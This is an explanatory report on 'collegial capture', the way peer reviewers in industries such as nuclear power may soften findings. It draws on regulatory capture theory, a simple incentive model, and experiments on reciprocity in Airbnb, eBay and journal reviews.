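# Collegial capture and reluctance to criticize among industry peer reviewers

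## What industry peer review is and how its findings can be softened

Industry peer review is the inspection of one organisation by practitioners from others in the same industry, who measure it against the industry's own standards. Nuclear operators review one another's plants, accounting firms review one another's audit work, and doctors and hospital staff assess their colleagues elsewhere. States do something similar when they send experts to examine each other's regulators. Reviewers report weaknesses, called *findings*, which the reviewed organisation is supposed to fix. The case for using peers is that people who do a job know where it goes wrong. The worry is that they also share training, careers and assumptions with those they inspect, and may later be inspected by them, so they may not report everything they see. The same worry now applies to artificial intelligence, where few people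 can examine the most advanced systems.

Most readers will know peer review from science. *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime* (Washington, 1997) dates the refereeing of scientific manuscripts to about 1752 and adds that doctors have judged one another's work for centuries. A journal referee reads a manuscript, often anonymously, and can help to keep it out of print, whereas an industry reviewer spends weeks inside a working organisation, eats lunch with its staff, and usually has no power to stop anything. Washington argues that all forms of peer review work by defining a group of equals and then using peer pressure and public scrutiny to discourage members from falling short. Many industry reviews are confidential, so they rely on peer pressure alone.

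Government inspection differs from peer review because the inspector has legal powers. Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen (2003), in *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process*, observed that the possibility of intervention makes regulators' reviews quite formal, whereas peers can talk more openly. An auditor earns a fee for an opinion that outsiders such as investors rely on. The nuclear reviewers whom Wahlström and colleagues described received only their direct costs, and the "customer" for their work was the manager of the plant under review.

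### A nuclear plant review from invitation to follow-up

Two bodies run most international reviews of nuclear plants. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which the operators own, began its reviews in 1991, modelled on an American programme of confidential reviews. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, has sent out Operational Safety Review Teams (OSARTs) since 1982. IAEA teams apply the agency's safety standards instead of the operators' own, so their reviews are closely related to industry peer review but not strictly an example of it. But the two kinds of review have similar structures and teams, and the IAEA publishes its handbooks, while much of WANO's guidance is on a members-only website.

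A review starts with a request from the host. For a newly built reactor, the head of the utility writes to WANO 18 to 24 months ahead, according to WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025), a guideline by an industry working group. WANO membership obliges operators to host reviews, and since the Fukushima accident of 2011 WANO has moved towards one every four years. The plant therefore has plenty of time to prepare, and the guideline recommends a dedicated team, a self-assessment of every area and sessions in which managers challenge the results. Much of this is good for safety, since the plant can repair faults before the visit. But Wahlström and colleagues noted that some plants assess themselves partly to stay ahead of the reviewers and reduce the number of observations. The report will also miss bad habits that staff suspend for the fortnight of the visit. The host also has some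 influence over what the reviewers examine. Under the IAEA's *How to OSART* (2023), the agency tailors the review areas to the host's request and settles the scope at a preparatory meeting.

A WANO review team in 2003 had a leader, an assistant leader and two reviewers for each area, such as operations or maintenance. WANO invited outside members only from other nuclear plants. An IAEA team has up to 16 experts, each with at least ten years in the nuclear field, and none of the host country's nationality. The nationality rule does not exclude acquaintances. Washington reported in 1997 that the pool of candidates was so small that most of the experts knew, or knew of, each other, and that no state had ever refused a nominee. A small pool also makes it more likely that everyone on the team learned to overlook the same things.

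In reviews of new reactors, a senior member of the plant's staff also joins the review team full-time to explain the plant and challenge the reviewers' conclusions. The IAEA's *Corporate OSART Guidelines* (2022), which cover reviews of operators' headquarters, describe a similar role for a "host corporate peer", whom the team invites to its daily meetings. Reviewers must therefore raise tentative suspicions about the host in front of its representative.

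On site, reviewers read documents, interview staff and watch people work. The WANO review that Wahlström and colleagues described took about three weeks, but the first week went on training and familiarisation, which left only about two weeks to review a nuclear power station. The IAEA's headquarters guidelines require reviewers to get permission from the host manager responsible for an area the day before they interview that manager's subordinates, and they allow a supervisor to sit in. They also instruct reviewers not to "provoke or criticise the senior management". An operator who knows about a skipped safety check may well keep quiet in those conditions.

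Each evening the team compares notes. WANO reviewers ask "so what" about every observation, then group those that pass under headings until they have a manageable list of problems. This filter is sensible because a long list of minor defects would be of little use. It also puts the burden of proof on the reviewer, and Wahlström and colleagues pointed out that it can be very hard to show that a particular observation threatens safety. The team leader must also "polish blunt statements" until they are reasonably diplomatic.

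Reviewers discuss their findings with the host plant as they develop them. They brief their counterparts at the plant daily, share written drafts and develop the findings with what the WANO guideline calls the counterparts' "input and insights". The IAEA's checklist for a well-made finding includes whether the counterpart agrees with the facts. These discussions can improve the report, because the reviewers are strangers to the plant, often work from translated documents and will sometimes misunderstand what they see. But the same meetings and procedure that let counterparts correct mistakes also let them persuade reviewers to weaken a true finding.

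A finding's force then depends on its grade. The IAEA has two main grades: a *recommendation* states what the host "should" do, and a *suggestion* states what it "should consider". The IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?* says that recommendations concern improvements the plant should make, while a suggestion concerns an opportunity for further improvement. The headquarters guidelines also allow "encouragements", a lower grade for concerns that meet neither definition. WANO reviewers of new reactors can record lesser gaps only in their observation notes. The plant may receive these notes as a package, which the guideline advises it to distribute with care. The plant's engineers can still use the notes, but a chief executive who reads only the final report will not see them.

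At the IAEA's exit meeting on the last day, reviewers present their results to senior managers and, at headquarters reviews, to the national regulator too. The host and the regulator can then comment before the agency finalises the text. For headquarters reviews, the IAEA lifts its restriction on the report after 90 days unless the member state objects. In the WANO process that Wahlström and colleagues described, by contrast, the team leader finished the report three to five weeks after the visit and then presented it to the chief executive and the plant manager, and the results stayed confidential. The reports that outsiders can read may be the ones most likely to be mild. Wahlström and colleagues thought that IAEA reports were often "quite diplomatic" because the results often became public, and that confidentiality let WANO's reviewers be more open.

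After 12 to 18 months, a smaller IAEA team returns and grades progress on each issue as resolved, satisfactory or insufficient. WANO now follows up at two years. These visits concentrate on the issues in the first report, so a weakness dropped before then will usually not be raised again, although an IAEA headquarters team may in exceptional cases raise a new issue. Hosts do not always act on the findings they receive. Washington cites the suggestion that states ignore many recommendations, possibly because they want a clean bill of health more than advice. The IAEA does not offer one, and World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews* reports that OSART teams do not attempt to evaluate a plant's overall safety performance.

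These procedures show where a weakness could get lost. They do not show how often it happens.

### Three failures that look alike from outside

In an invented example, operators at a plant must open and close a backup cooling valve once a month to prove that it still moves. In busy months the night shift skips the test and initials the sheet anyway. A review team visits for two weeks, and its report contains nothing alarming about the valve. This could have happened in at least three ways.

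The reviewer may not have seen the problem, because the sheet was complete, the reviewer worked days, and nobody mentioned it. Or the reviewer may have noticed twelve sets of initials in the same pen and thought nothing of it, because people at their own plant fill in sheets the same way. The second case is a *shared blind spot*, a weakness that reviewers all miss because they were trained to make the same assumptions. A stricter reviewer with the same training would have missed it too, since neither dishonesty nor politeness was the cause.

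Alternatively, the reviewer notices the problem but does not report it. For example, an operator lets slip over coffee that the test "doesn't always happen". The reviewer believes this and thinks it is serious, but the counterpart has been helpful all week and the operator might get into trouble. The reviewer does not mention the remark at the evening meeting, and the final report omits the problem, just as in the first case.

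In the remaining version, the reviewer speaks up, writing in the first draft that operators sign for tests they have not done. At the team meeting someone asks "so what", since the valve has opened every time the plant has needed it. The counterpart says that it happened only twice and that a supervisor has dealt with it. By the last evening, the sentence has become a suggestion that the plant should consider reinforcing its expectations for routine testing. The suggestion is accurate, but a chief executive could read it without realizing that anyone had falsified a record.

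The second and third cases are *softened findings*, in which the reviewer saw a weakness but the report omits it, words it mildly or grades it as less serious than the reviewer believed. The first case is not softening, because the reviewer reported what they believed. The cases call for different remedies. A reviewer from another industry might catch the blind spot but would not stop a team leader from watering down drafts. Keeping the drafts would expose that, but not a remark that was never put in writing.

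The reviewer may also have been right to drop the finding. Perhaps the counterpart showed that the night shift had tested the valve all along under a different procedure number. The published report would look the same in either case.

### Regulatory, cultural and collegial capture

*Collegial capture* is a bias towards the reviewed organisation that comes from shared norms, careers and relationships, without any bribe or order. This report uses the phrase as a label, not as the name of an established theory. The bias is one possible cause of softened findings. Others include fear of a lawsuit and the calculation that the host may later review the reviewer's own organisation.

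The term "collegial capture" borrows from *regulatory capture*, which the American Social Science Research Council (SSRC) describes in its simplest form as regulators creating rules that favour the industry and run against the public interest. In the classic account, the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries actively seek regulation and shape it to their own benefit, offering politicians votes and money in return. One benefit is protection from competitors. Carpenter and Moss's *Introduction* to the 2013 collection *Preventing Regulatory Capture* reports the critics' charge that captured regulators let incumbent firms block new ones. The usual evidence for capture includes heavy spending on lobbying and what Baxter's *Understanding Regulatory Capture* calls constantly revolving doors, through which regulators and the regulated change places.

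In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar James Kwak (2013) proposed a form of capture among American financial regulators that needs no exchange of favours. According to a summary in ProMarket, an online publication on economics and regulation, regulators are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from people they see as part of their own group, regard as having higher status, or know socially. An honest regulator can therefore still drift towards the industry's view of the world.

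Collegial capture is much like Kwak's idea, since identity and relationships matter in both. But Kwak's regulators start outside the industry and get drawn in, while peer reviewers are openly insiders from the start. The beneficiary can also differ. In Stigler's theory a captured regulator serves the industry, whereas a lenient peer reviewer serves one member of it, possibly at the expense of the rest. Wahlström and colleagues pointed out that the whole nuclear industry suffers from its worst performers, which gives peers a reason to be strict.

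Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, wrote that the hard part was telling cultural capture apart from "plain old ideology", meaning regulators who decide according to their own beliefs. Peer review has the same difficulty when an engineer grades the valve test as minor because they sincerely think it is minor. If that opinion came from twenty years among people who skip the test, shared norms have biased the engineer's judgement, but there is still no softening to detect.

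### Why a mild report proves little

A mild report may mean that the plant is good or that the reviewer was lenient. Suppose a plant has *N* weaknesses, the reviewer sees a share *s* of them, and a share *r* of those reaches the report at full strength. The report then contains *N* × *s* × *r* full-strength findings. It would contain 8 if the plant had 10 weaknesses and the reviewer saw 80 percent of them and softened none. It would also contain 8 if the plant had 20 weaknesses and the reviewer either saw 80 percent and softened half, or saw only 40 percent and softened none. A reader who has only the report cannot tell these cases apart.

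Critics raised this problem with Kwak, who replied in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), "I completely concede the identification problem." Regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them, and nobody keeps good data on regulators' social lives. The same problem applies to reviewers, so evidence that they soften findings has to come from outside their reports. There are three main possible sources.

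A *benchmark inspection* is a second inspection of the same organisation by someone outside the peer system. If the outsider finds 16 weaknesses where the peers reported 8, the peers were less strict, but the comparison doesn't show whether they missed the other 8 or withheld them. The comparison is weaker still if conditions changed between the two visits. An outsider with the same training may also share the peers' blind spots, in which case the two inspections will agree because both missed the same weaknesses.

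An experiment can partly separate the effect of the reviewer's relationship with the host from differences in what reviewers see. The researcher decides what the file contains, gives the same file to every reviewer, and varies only the relationship, for example by telling half of them that the host will review them next. With enough randomly assigned reviewers, a consistent difference between the groups must come from what the researcher varied. The experiment is less realistic than an actual review because nobody has to face a colleague of fifteen years at an exit meeting.

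The remaining evidence is reviewers' own admissions, in anonymous surveys, testimony and internal memos. Admissions are the most direct evidence of softening, because softening is a gap between what a reviewer believed and what the report contains, and only the reviewer knows what they believed. But people tend to under-report conduct that reflects badly on them, and those who do speak up may not be typical. If someone kept an early draft and the wording later changed, that draft is better evidence.

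## Why a peer might hold back, and why a peer might not

A reviewer who notices a serious weakness has reasons both to report it and to keep quiet. Economists and legal scholars have studied these motives, mostly in models of regulators and auditors, and their theories differ on when peers will be strict.

### A rule for when to report

A simple rule combines the motives. A reviewer reports a weakness if

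*v* + *S* + *g* > *k* + *d* × *p* × *R*

The left side adds up the gains from reporting. *v* is the professional value of candour, such as self-respect or a name for good work. *S* is the reviewer's share of the accident loss that reporting averts, and *g* is any gain from a rival's embarrassment. On the right, *k* is the immediate damage to the relationship, such as an unpleasant exit meeting, and *R* is the harm from retaliation. Retaliation may never come, so *R* is weighted by *p*, the chance that the same party or its friends will review the reviewer in turn. It would also come later, and people care less about later losses, so the rule includes *d*, a discount factor between 0 and 1.

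Suppose *v* = 1, *S* = 2, *g* = 0, *k* = 1, *d* = 0.9 and *R* = 4. These numbers are invented and their units are arbitrary.

| Situation | Gain from reporting | Cost of reporting | Reviewer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large review pool (*p* = 0.05) | 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 | 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 4 = 1.18 | Reports |
| Small review pool (*p* = 0.6) | 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 | 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 4 = 3.16 | Stays silent |
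| Large review pool, no shared loss (*S* = 0) | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 4 = 1.18 | Stays silent |

The same reviewer reports the same weakness in only one of the three settings, but this result depends on the numbers chosen. A reviewer with a stronger professional conscience, say *v* = 2, would report it in all three.

Real reviewers can also report a problem mildly instead of reporting it in full or staying silent. If a mild suggestion brings half the gain of a full-strength finding and a quarter of the loss, then in the small pool it is worth 1.5 − 0.79 = 0.71, compared with 0 for silence and 3 − 3.16 = −0.16 for full candour. In the large pool, full candour is still best. If reviewers reason this way, small pools will produce more softened findings than missing ones, and the mild grades that many review systems offer will make softening easier.

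### Reciprocity

The idea that future encounters affect present behaviour comes from the theory of repeated games. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, modelled a regulator and a firm that meet repeatedly. The paper's example draws on two Californian pollution cases, with some hypothetical figures. If the firm complies willingly and the regulator is flexible, emissions fall by 100 tons a year and the firm pays $2 million. If they fight, emissions fall by 75 tons and the firm pays $3 million. Both sides prefer cooperation to fighting, but a firm that deceives a trusting regulator pays only $1 million, so in a single encounter it will be tempted to cheat.

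When a regulator and a firm expect to meet again, the regulator can play "tit for tat", staying flexible until the firm cheats and then being strict in the next round. A firm that cheats once saves $1 million, then pays $2 million more than usual in the next round while it wins back the regulator's trust. Cheating therefore pays only if the firm values a dollar in the next round at less than 50 cents today. Scholz calculates that value by multiplying the ordinary discount for waiting by the chance of another round, *d* × *p* in the rule above. The invented reviewer happens to have the same threshold. Reporting brings a net gain of 2 now and risks a loss of 4 later, so the reviewer does better by staying silent once *d* × *p* exceeds one half, or once *p* exceeds about 0.56.

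Two plants that review each other can also play tit for tat, but for them cooperation could mean leaving out each other's weaknesses. The public would then get a less accurate report, whereas in Scholz's example it gets cleaner air when the two sides cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) argued in *Tripartism* that the conditions that help regulators and firms cooperate often encourage capture and corruption too. Rotating inspectors between firms reduces capture, but it also prevents the cooperation that Scholz wanted. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups a role in regulation, although they also concluded that some forms of capture are desirable.

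Where reviewers usually leave things out, an offended plant can retaliate against the reviewer's plant just by reporting everything it sees there. Its engineers don't have to risk their good name by inventing findings. *R* is then the difference between a candid review and a lenient one, which is small for a plant with few weaknesses. So if reviewers keep quiet because they fear retaliation, those from the best plants should be the strictest.

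Economists' models of collusion usually involve a bribe, which collegial capture by definition does not. Some of their results may still apply, because a host can offer goodwill instead. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models shareholders who use an auditor to check on a manager. In that model, a harsher punishment for the manager raises the bribe that the manager may offer. Likewise, the more a bad finding harms a plant manager, the more the manager will resent the reviewer who reports it. Tougher consequences for hosts could therefore lead to milder reports.

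Collusion can also affect how hard a reviewer looks for weaknesses. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) argued that coalitions within an organisation may greatly reduce supervisory effort as well as communication. A reviewer who expects to keep quiet about weaknesses has little reason to search for them, and can then write an honest report with very little in it. Collusion can therefore lead to thin reports as well as softened findings.

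Khalil and Lawarree (2006) found that an auditor can be useless if the auditor's independence is fairly easy to compromise, even when the sanctions for fraud are very stiff. Both papers point to outsiders as a remedy. Kofman and Lawarree compared internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external ones, who are expensive but do not, and showed that the best contract may include random external audits. In the small pool above, silence beats full reporting by only 0.16. A 10 percent chance of an outside check that would expose the omission, with a penalty of 2, lowers the expected payoff from silence by 0.2, which makes reporting the better choice. Without the shared loss, however, the margin would be 2.16, and the penalty would have to exceed 21.6 at the same chance of a check.

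### Shared liability and the hostage argument

*Shared liability*, in which one member's failure costs all the others, gives peers a reason to be strict. American nuclear plants share liability under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear accident insurance. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, explain that after a major accident the owner of every reactor in the country would pay an equal levy towards the damage, at that time up to $5 million. By 2002 the figure was $80-90 million per reactor, according to testimony to the U.S. Senate. The nuclear power commentator Devanney concludes that the plants in effect insure one another.

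Even so, the levy gives a reviewer less reason to speak up than its size suggests. Dubin and Rothwell assumed that an average reactor has a 0.03 percent chance of an accident each year and that a new set of safety systems would reduce this to 0.027 percent. The improvement is worth 0.00003 × $90 million, or $2,700 a year, to the owner of another reactor who faces a $90 million levy. Fixing a much worse weakness would be worth more, and a company with ten reactors would pay ten levies. But the levy falls on the company, not on the reviewer who has to sit through the exit meeting.

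Equal levies also do little to make owners improve their own plants. In Dubin and Rothwell's model, an owner with a $5 million levy installs the safety systems 3.81 years after the regulator requires them. Raising the levy to $65 million shortens the delay only to 3.58 years. If owners who install the systems also get 30 percent off the levy, the delay falls to 1.65 years. Charging riskier plants more therefore works much better, but someone has to judge which plants are riskier. If peer reviewers supplied the ratings, a bad rating would cost the host money, so hosts would have more reason to press for a good one.

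An accident at one firm can hurt others in more ways than through a levy. In the Tuck School of Business's *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, Andrew King says that every chemical company faced financial losses, more regulation and public pressure after an accident, no matter who was at fault. Share prices of companies with related operations fell in the days after each accident. King calls this a commons problem, in which firms that pursue their own short-term interests destroy something they all depend on. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, similarly treats industry self-regulation as collective action to protect the whole industry's reputation.

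Suppose, continuing with the invented numbers, that 100 plants each stand to lose 2 if a weakness goes unreported. A reviewer in the small pool who stays silent instead of reporting in full is better off by 0.16, while the other 99 plants are worse off by 198 in total. All the plants would gain from an agreement to be candid, but each reviewer would still be tempted to break it.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes how an industry can enforce such an agreement. The book studies the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear operators set up in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators were "hostages" because another accident anywhere could ruin them all. Rees calls their response *communitarian regulation*, in which an industry governs itself as a community. It depends on "industrial morality",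 meaning shared standards of responsible conduct, and on "communal pressure" to meet them. According to a summary of the book in Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), INPO grades the plants and announces the best and worst at an annual meeting of top executives, in what might be called "management by embarrassment". It also cultivates ties with chief executives so that it can appeal to them when plant managers are stubborn.

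In the rule, industrial morality raises *v*. An increase from 1 to 1.5 would be enough to make the reviewer in the small pool report. A central body such as INPO may also reduce *k* and *R*, because the host can blame the institute instead of an individual engineer. Gunningham and Rees (1997) wrote that economists had largely ignored this kind of control because they focus on individuals instead of groups. Their criticism also applies to the rule, which treats *v* and *k* as fixed even though colleagues partly determine both. But if a profession values loyalty more than candour, pressure from colleagues will make its reviewers more lenient.

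The chemical industry shows another way the hostage argument can fail. King found that accidents did much less damage to other companies' share prices after the industry started a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care. Yet the programme had neither attracted more responsible firms nor caused its members to improve, according to research described in the Tuck School of Business article. If investors stop punishing a whole industry for one firm's accident, *S* shrinks, and so does each firm's reason to police the others. A programme that reassures outsiders before it makes firms safer could therefore undermine itself.

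*S* also includes fear of regulators. Stoneturn Consultants note Rees's point that the nuclear industry founded INPO partly to escape stricter government regulation. The theory suggests that American plants would be less safe without the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), because operators would have one less reason to worry about each other's mistakes. Devanney disagrees and thinks INPO would keep the plants just as safe. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, a presidential commission considered an oil industry version of INPO. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any new body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

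### Expertise and shared blind spots

These incentives matter only if the reviewer notices the weakness. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, cite DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality as the probability that the auditor both discovers a breach and reports it. The main argument for using peers is that they are better at discovering weaknesses.

The general case for self-regulation, as Bowen (2019) summarises it, is that it can be cheaper than government regulation because the people with the best information and expertise make the decisions. Bowen adds that there is mounting evidence that industry schemes too often fail to fix the problems they are meant to solve. Scientific American's *Safety First* makes the case for nuclear plants, where inspectors from other plants can point out overlooked flaws and spread good practice through the industry. Devanney retells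 a story from the manager of a university research reactor, who used to plant an obvious but harmless error in the paperwork before each NRC inspection. The inspector would find it, the manager would apologise, and both would be satisfied. This is only an anecdote from a critic of the NRC, but an experienced operator would probably have been harder to distract. Peers may also have better access. INPO has argued that its experts and plant staff can communicate freely because its assessments are private.

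But the training that helps peers recognise some weaknesses can lead them to miss others. If three reviewers each miss 30 percent of a plant's flaws and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss a given flaw is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent.

Now suppose that one flaw in five lies where all three are blind, perhaps because their training taught them all to trust the same kind of gauge. Out of 100 flaws, each reviewer misses those 20 and another 10 of the remaining 80, which is still 30 in total. Outside the blind spot, each reviewer's miss rate is therefore 10/80, or 12.5 percent. The chance that all three miss a flaw is

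0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.125³ = 0.2 + 0.0016 ≈ 0.202

or about 20 percent. Each reviewer is exactly as good as before, but the team misses over seven times as many flaws. Greater honesty would not help, and nor would a fourth reviewer with the same training, since the team would still miss just over 20 percent.

Adding a less skilled outsider could help much more than adding a third peer. Two of these peers together miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² = 21.25 percent of flaws. If the third member is an outsider who misses half of all flaws, but whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs, the team misses half of 21.25 percent, or about 11 percent. This assumes the outsider understands what they are looking at. Someone who knows nothing about reactors may miss nearly everything, and then the team would be little better than two peers.

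Shared training can also make reviewers less willing to report problems. An engineer trained to think that skipping a valve test is harmless will notice the skipped test but set *S* close to zero. To an outsider, the engineer's report may look the same as one from a frightened reviewer.

### Where the theories disagree

The theories lead to different expectations about four features of a review system.

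| | Reciprocity | Shared liability | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host chooses the reviewer | Softer | Little change | More misses if the host picks people like its own staff |
| A competitor reviews | Softer if the roles will reverse | Strict only if an accident would hurt the competitor too | Same misses as other peers |
| Small pool | Softer | Stricter if few firms share the loss | More misses |
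| Confidential report | Stricter | Stricter | No direct effect |

A reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid writing a harsh report, even if the host never reviews anyone. The host's choice of reviewer can also matter when no reviewer changes their behaviour. If half the available reviewers are lenient by temperament and the host knows which half, it can get a mild report by choosing one of them, without pressuring anyone.

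Competitors are the one case in which *g* is likely to be large. In the small pool, a gain of 0.5 from a rival's embarrassment would be enough to make the reviewer speak up. But a rival gains from false or exaggerated findings as well as true ones, so competitors may be stricter without being more accurate. Devanney complains that the big utilities control INPO and are not inclined to welcome new competition. Antitrust law may also be an obstacle, since Scientific American reports that oil companies might need an exemption before they could inspect each other's rigs.

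Small pools provide the clearest test. If reviewers mainly fear retaliation, they should be more lenient in a small pool, where they will meet the same people again. Shared liability can have the opposite effect, because each firm's stake is ten times larger when five firms split a loss than when fifty do. But the chance of meeting again depends on the number of reviewers, while each firm's stake depends on the number of firms that would share the loss. In a large industry that relies on a handful of reviewers, those reviewers are likely to meet again and each firm has little at stake.

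Confidentiality is less useful for telling the theories apart, because both predict more candour in private. A private finding embarrasses the host less, so the host has less reason to retaliate, and it spares the rest of the industry bad publicity. But confidentiality also makes it harder for outsiders to notice what a review left out, so a reviewer who stays silent takes little risk. A 1985 report by leaders of the American utility industry recommended naming both the excellent nuclear plants and those that needed special attention, and the industry rejected the idea. Stoneturn Consultants argue that INPO will never realise its full power until its conclusions are public, though they would leave publication to the plants' owners.

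## Experiments on identity, retaliation and who chooses the reviewer

The most useful experiments on reviewers' motives come from holiday lets, online auctions, medical journals and a pollution control scheme in India. In each, people judge someone else's conduct or work and may have a reason to be lenient.

### Hiding reviews until both sides have written

Airbnb, a website where people rent out their homes, asks guests and hosts to review each other after every stay. It used to publish each review as soon as it was submitted, so a guest who complained about a dirty kitchen might get a complaint about their own behaviour in return. In May 2014 Airbnb randomly assigned people to either this system or a new one that hid each review until both parties had written one or the time for reviewing had run out. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation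 Systems*, compared the two groups over about a month of stays, with 115,157 observations in one analysis.

The hidden reviews were harsher, as expected if fear of retaliation had been inflating the ratings, but only slightly. Guests gave five stars in 73 percent of their reviews under the new system and 74 percent under the old. A text classifier labeled 14 percent of guests' reviews negative, up from 13 percent. Among hosts' reviews of guests, the negative share rose by less than 0.2 percentage points from about 3 percent.

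*Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020), by two of the researchers, also reports the results in relative terms, which make them look more impressive. Guests wrote reviews with negative text 12 percent more often and hosts 17 percent more often, while the average rating from guests fell by 0.25 percent. Despite that lower average, one-star ratings by guests fell by 31 percent, as one would expect if some of the worst ratings under the old system had been retaliation.

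The new system also changed who wrote reviews. More people submitted one, partly because that was the only quick way to see the other side's review. Some of the extra criticism could therefore have come from people who would otherwise have said nothing, but Fradkin and colleagues concluded that ratings also fell because people retaliated less and returned fewer favours. They found that the franker reviews did not reduce adverse selection, in which poor listings survive because customers cannot tell them from good ones. When Airbnb extended the system to the whole site that July, ratings shifted in the same direction as in the experiment.

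The effect might be larger elsewhere, for at least two reasons. If most stays really were pleasant, guests had little criticism to suppress. The new system also only prevented hosts from retaliating in their replies. Hosts would still read the reviews eventually, and a guest who had spent a week in a host's spare room might not mention a dirty kitchen, to be kind.

Criticism can also go unrecorded when people don't leave reviews. In another Airbnb experiment that Holtz and Fradkin describe, the company offered a $25 coupon to half of a group of guests who had gone many days without reviewing their host. The offer raised review rates by 70 percent and lowered the rate of five-star reviews by eight percentage points. The missing reviews were, on average, less positive than the ones people wrote unprompted.

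### Retaliation on eBay and in the laboratory

Retaliation was easier to see on the auction site eBay. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers could rate each other positive, neutral or negative and everyone saw a rating immediately. When both sides left problematic feedback, the seller had rated second in more than 85 percent of cases. Sellers who gave a negative rating typically did so within a day if the buyer had rated them negatively, and after about three days if the buyer had rated them positively.

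The order of the ratings is better evidence of retaliation than matching complaints, because a bad transaction can leave both sides unhappy. The correlation between the two sides' ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and only 0.35 when the buyer did (1 would be perfect agreement). If both sides were just describing the same transaction, the order should not have mattered much.

While advising eBay on how to repair its rating system, Bolton and colleagues tested two repairs on 192 students in Cologne. In each of 60 rounds, three students bid for an item and a fourth sold it. The winner paid automatically, and the seller then chose what quality to deliver, from 0 to 100 percent. Buyers could not cheat, so a negative rating from a seller could only be retaliation. A third of the students used eBay's existing system, and a third rated each other blind, much as on Airbnb. The rest used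 the existing system, but buyers could add a separate rating of quality that the seller could not see before responding.

Blind rating reduced the correlation between the two sides' ratings from 0.68 to 0.41. Buyers' ratings were positive in 47 percent of cases, compared with 53 percent under the existing system. This six-percentage-point drop is much larger than the one-point drop on Airbnb, although the scales differ and the students were trading in a market designed to tempt sellers to cheat. After adjusting for quality, price and other factors, Bolton and colleagues found that buyers who left feedback were about 8 percentage points more likely to give a neutral or negative rating under either of the new systems.

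When quality was between 40 and 99 percent, buyers gave kinder ratings if the seller could retaliate. Under all three systems, buyers gave negative ratings for very low quality and positive ratings for perfect goods. If industry reviewers behave the same way, they will report an obvious disaster but soften their findings on the many weaknesses that could reasonably be called either serious or minor.

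Fewer people left feedback under blind rating. The share fell from about 80 to 68 percent among buyers and from about 60 to 34 percent among sellers. On Airbnb, where people were curious about their reviews, participation rose. The separate quality rating caused no significant drop in feedback, and it increased the market's efficiency, meaning the share of the possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers achieved, by 27 percent. Efficiency rose 16 percent under blind rating, but that could have been chance, since the experiment had only eight independent groups of students per system. eBay eventually adopted the separate rating.

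Bolton and colleagues also studied RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for work, which switched from open to blind ratings in 2005. Across 192,392 transactions, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from an average of 0.62 before the change to 0.21 afterwards, but the average rating did not change significantly. The study compared ratings over time without random assignment, so other changes on the site may have contributed. Still, as on Airbnb, blind rating clearly weakened reciprocity, while average ratings hardly moved.

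### Signing the review

People can't easily retaliate against a critic they can't identify. Many scientific journals keep reviewers anonymous partly for this reason, and some have tested what happens when reviewers sign their reviews.

The British Journal of Psychiatry asked its reviewers whether they would let authors see their names, and 245 (76 percent) agreed. The journal then randomly assigned 408 manuscripts to signed or unsigned review by these volunteers. The signed reviews were better, more courteous and slower to arrive. Reviewers who signed were also more likely to recommend publication. An earlier randomised trial, published in 1999, found that signing made no significant difference to quality, recommendations or the time taken.

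The two trials disagree about whether signing makes reviewers kinder, possibly because a specialist journal has a smaller circle of reviewers, who are more likely to meet the author at a conference or have the author review their next paper. This would fit the prediction that small pools produce softer reviews, but two trials are far too few to confirm it. The psychiatry trial may also have understated the effect of signing, because it could only include people willing to sign, and the 24 percent who refused may have included those with the most to fear.

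Nobody knew the true quality of the manuscripts, so it is also unclear which group of reviewers was right. The signed reviews may have been too generous, or anonymity may have let the other reviewers be needlessly harsh. A review can score well for quality and still be lenient, for example if it discusses a flaw thoroughly and politely but recommends publication.

In a later trial at the BMJ, a general medical journal, Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (*Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted*, 2010) told some reviewers that their signed reviews might appear on the journal's website. According to a summary in *Open peer review* (2011), from the European Association of Science Editors, the warning had no important effect on the quality of reviews, but it may have made fewer people willing to review and lengthened the time that reviews took. The BMJ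 still preferred openness, on ethical grounds. *Open versus blind peer review*, a later overview, lists the British Journal of Psychiatry among the journals that keep reviewers' names from authors.

An industry with thirty potential reviewers may not be able to tolerate the refusals that a journal with thousands can, especially if the people who refuse would have been the most critical.

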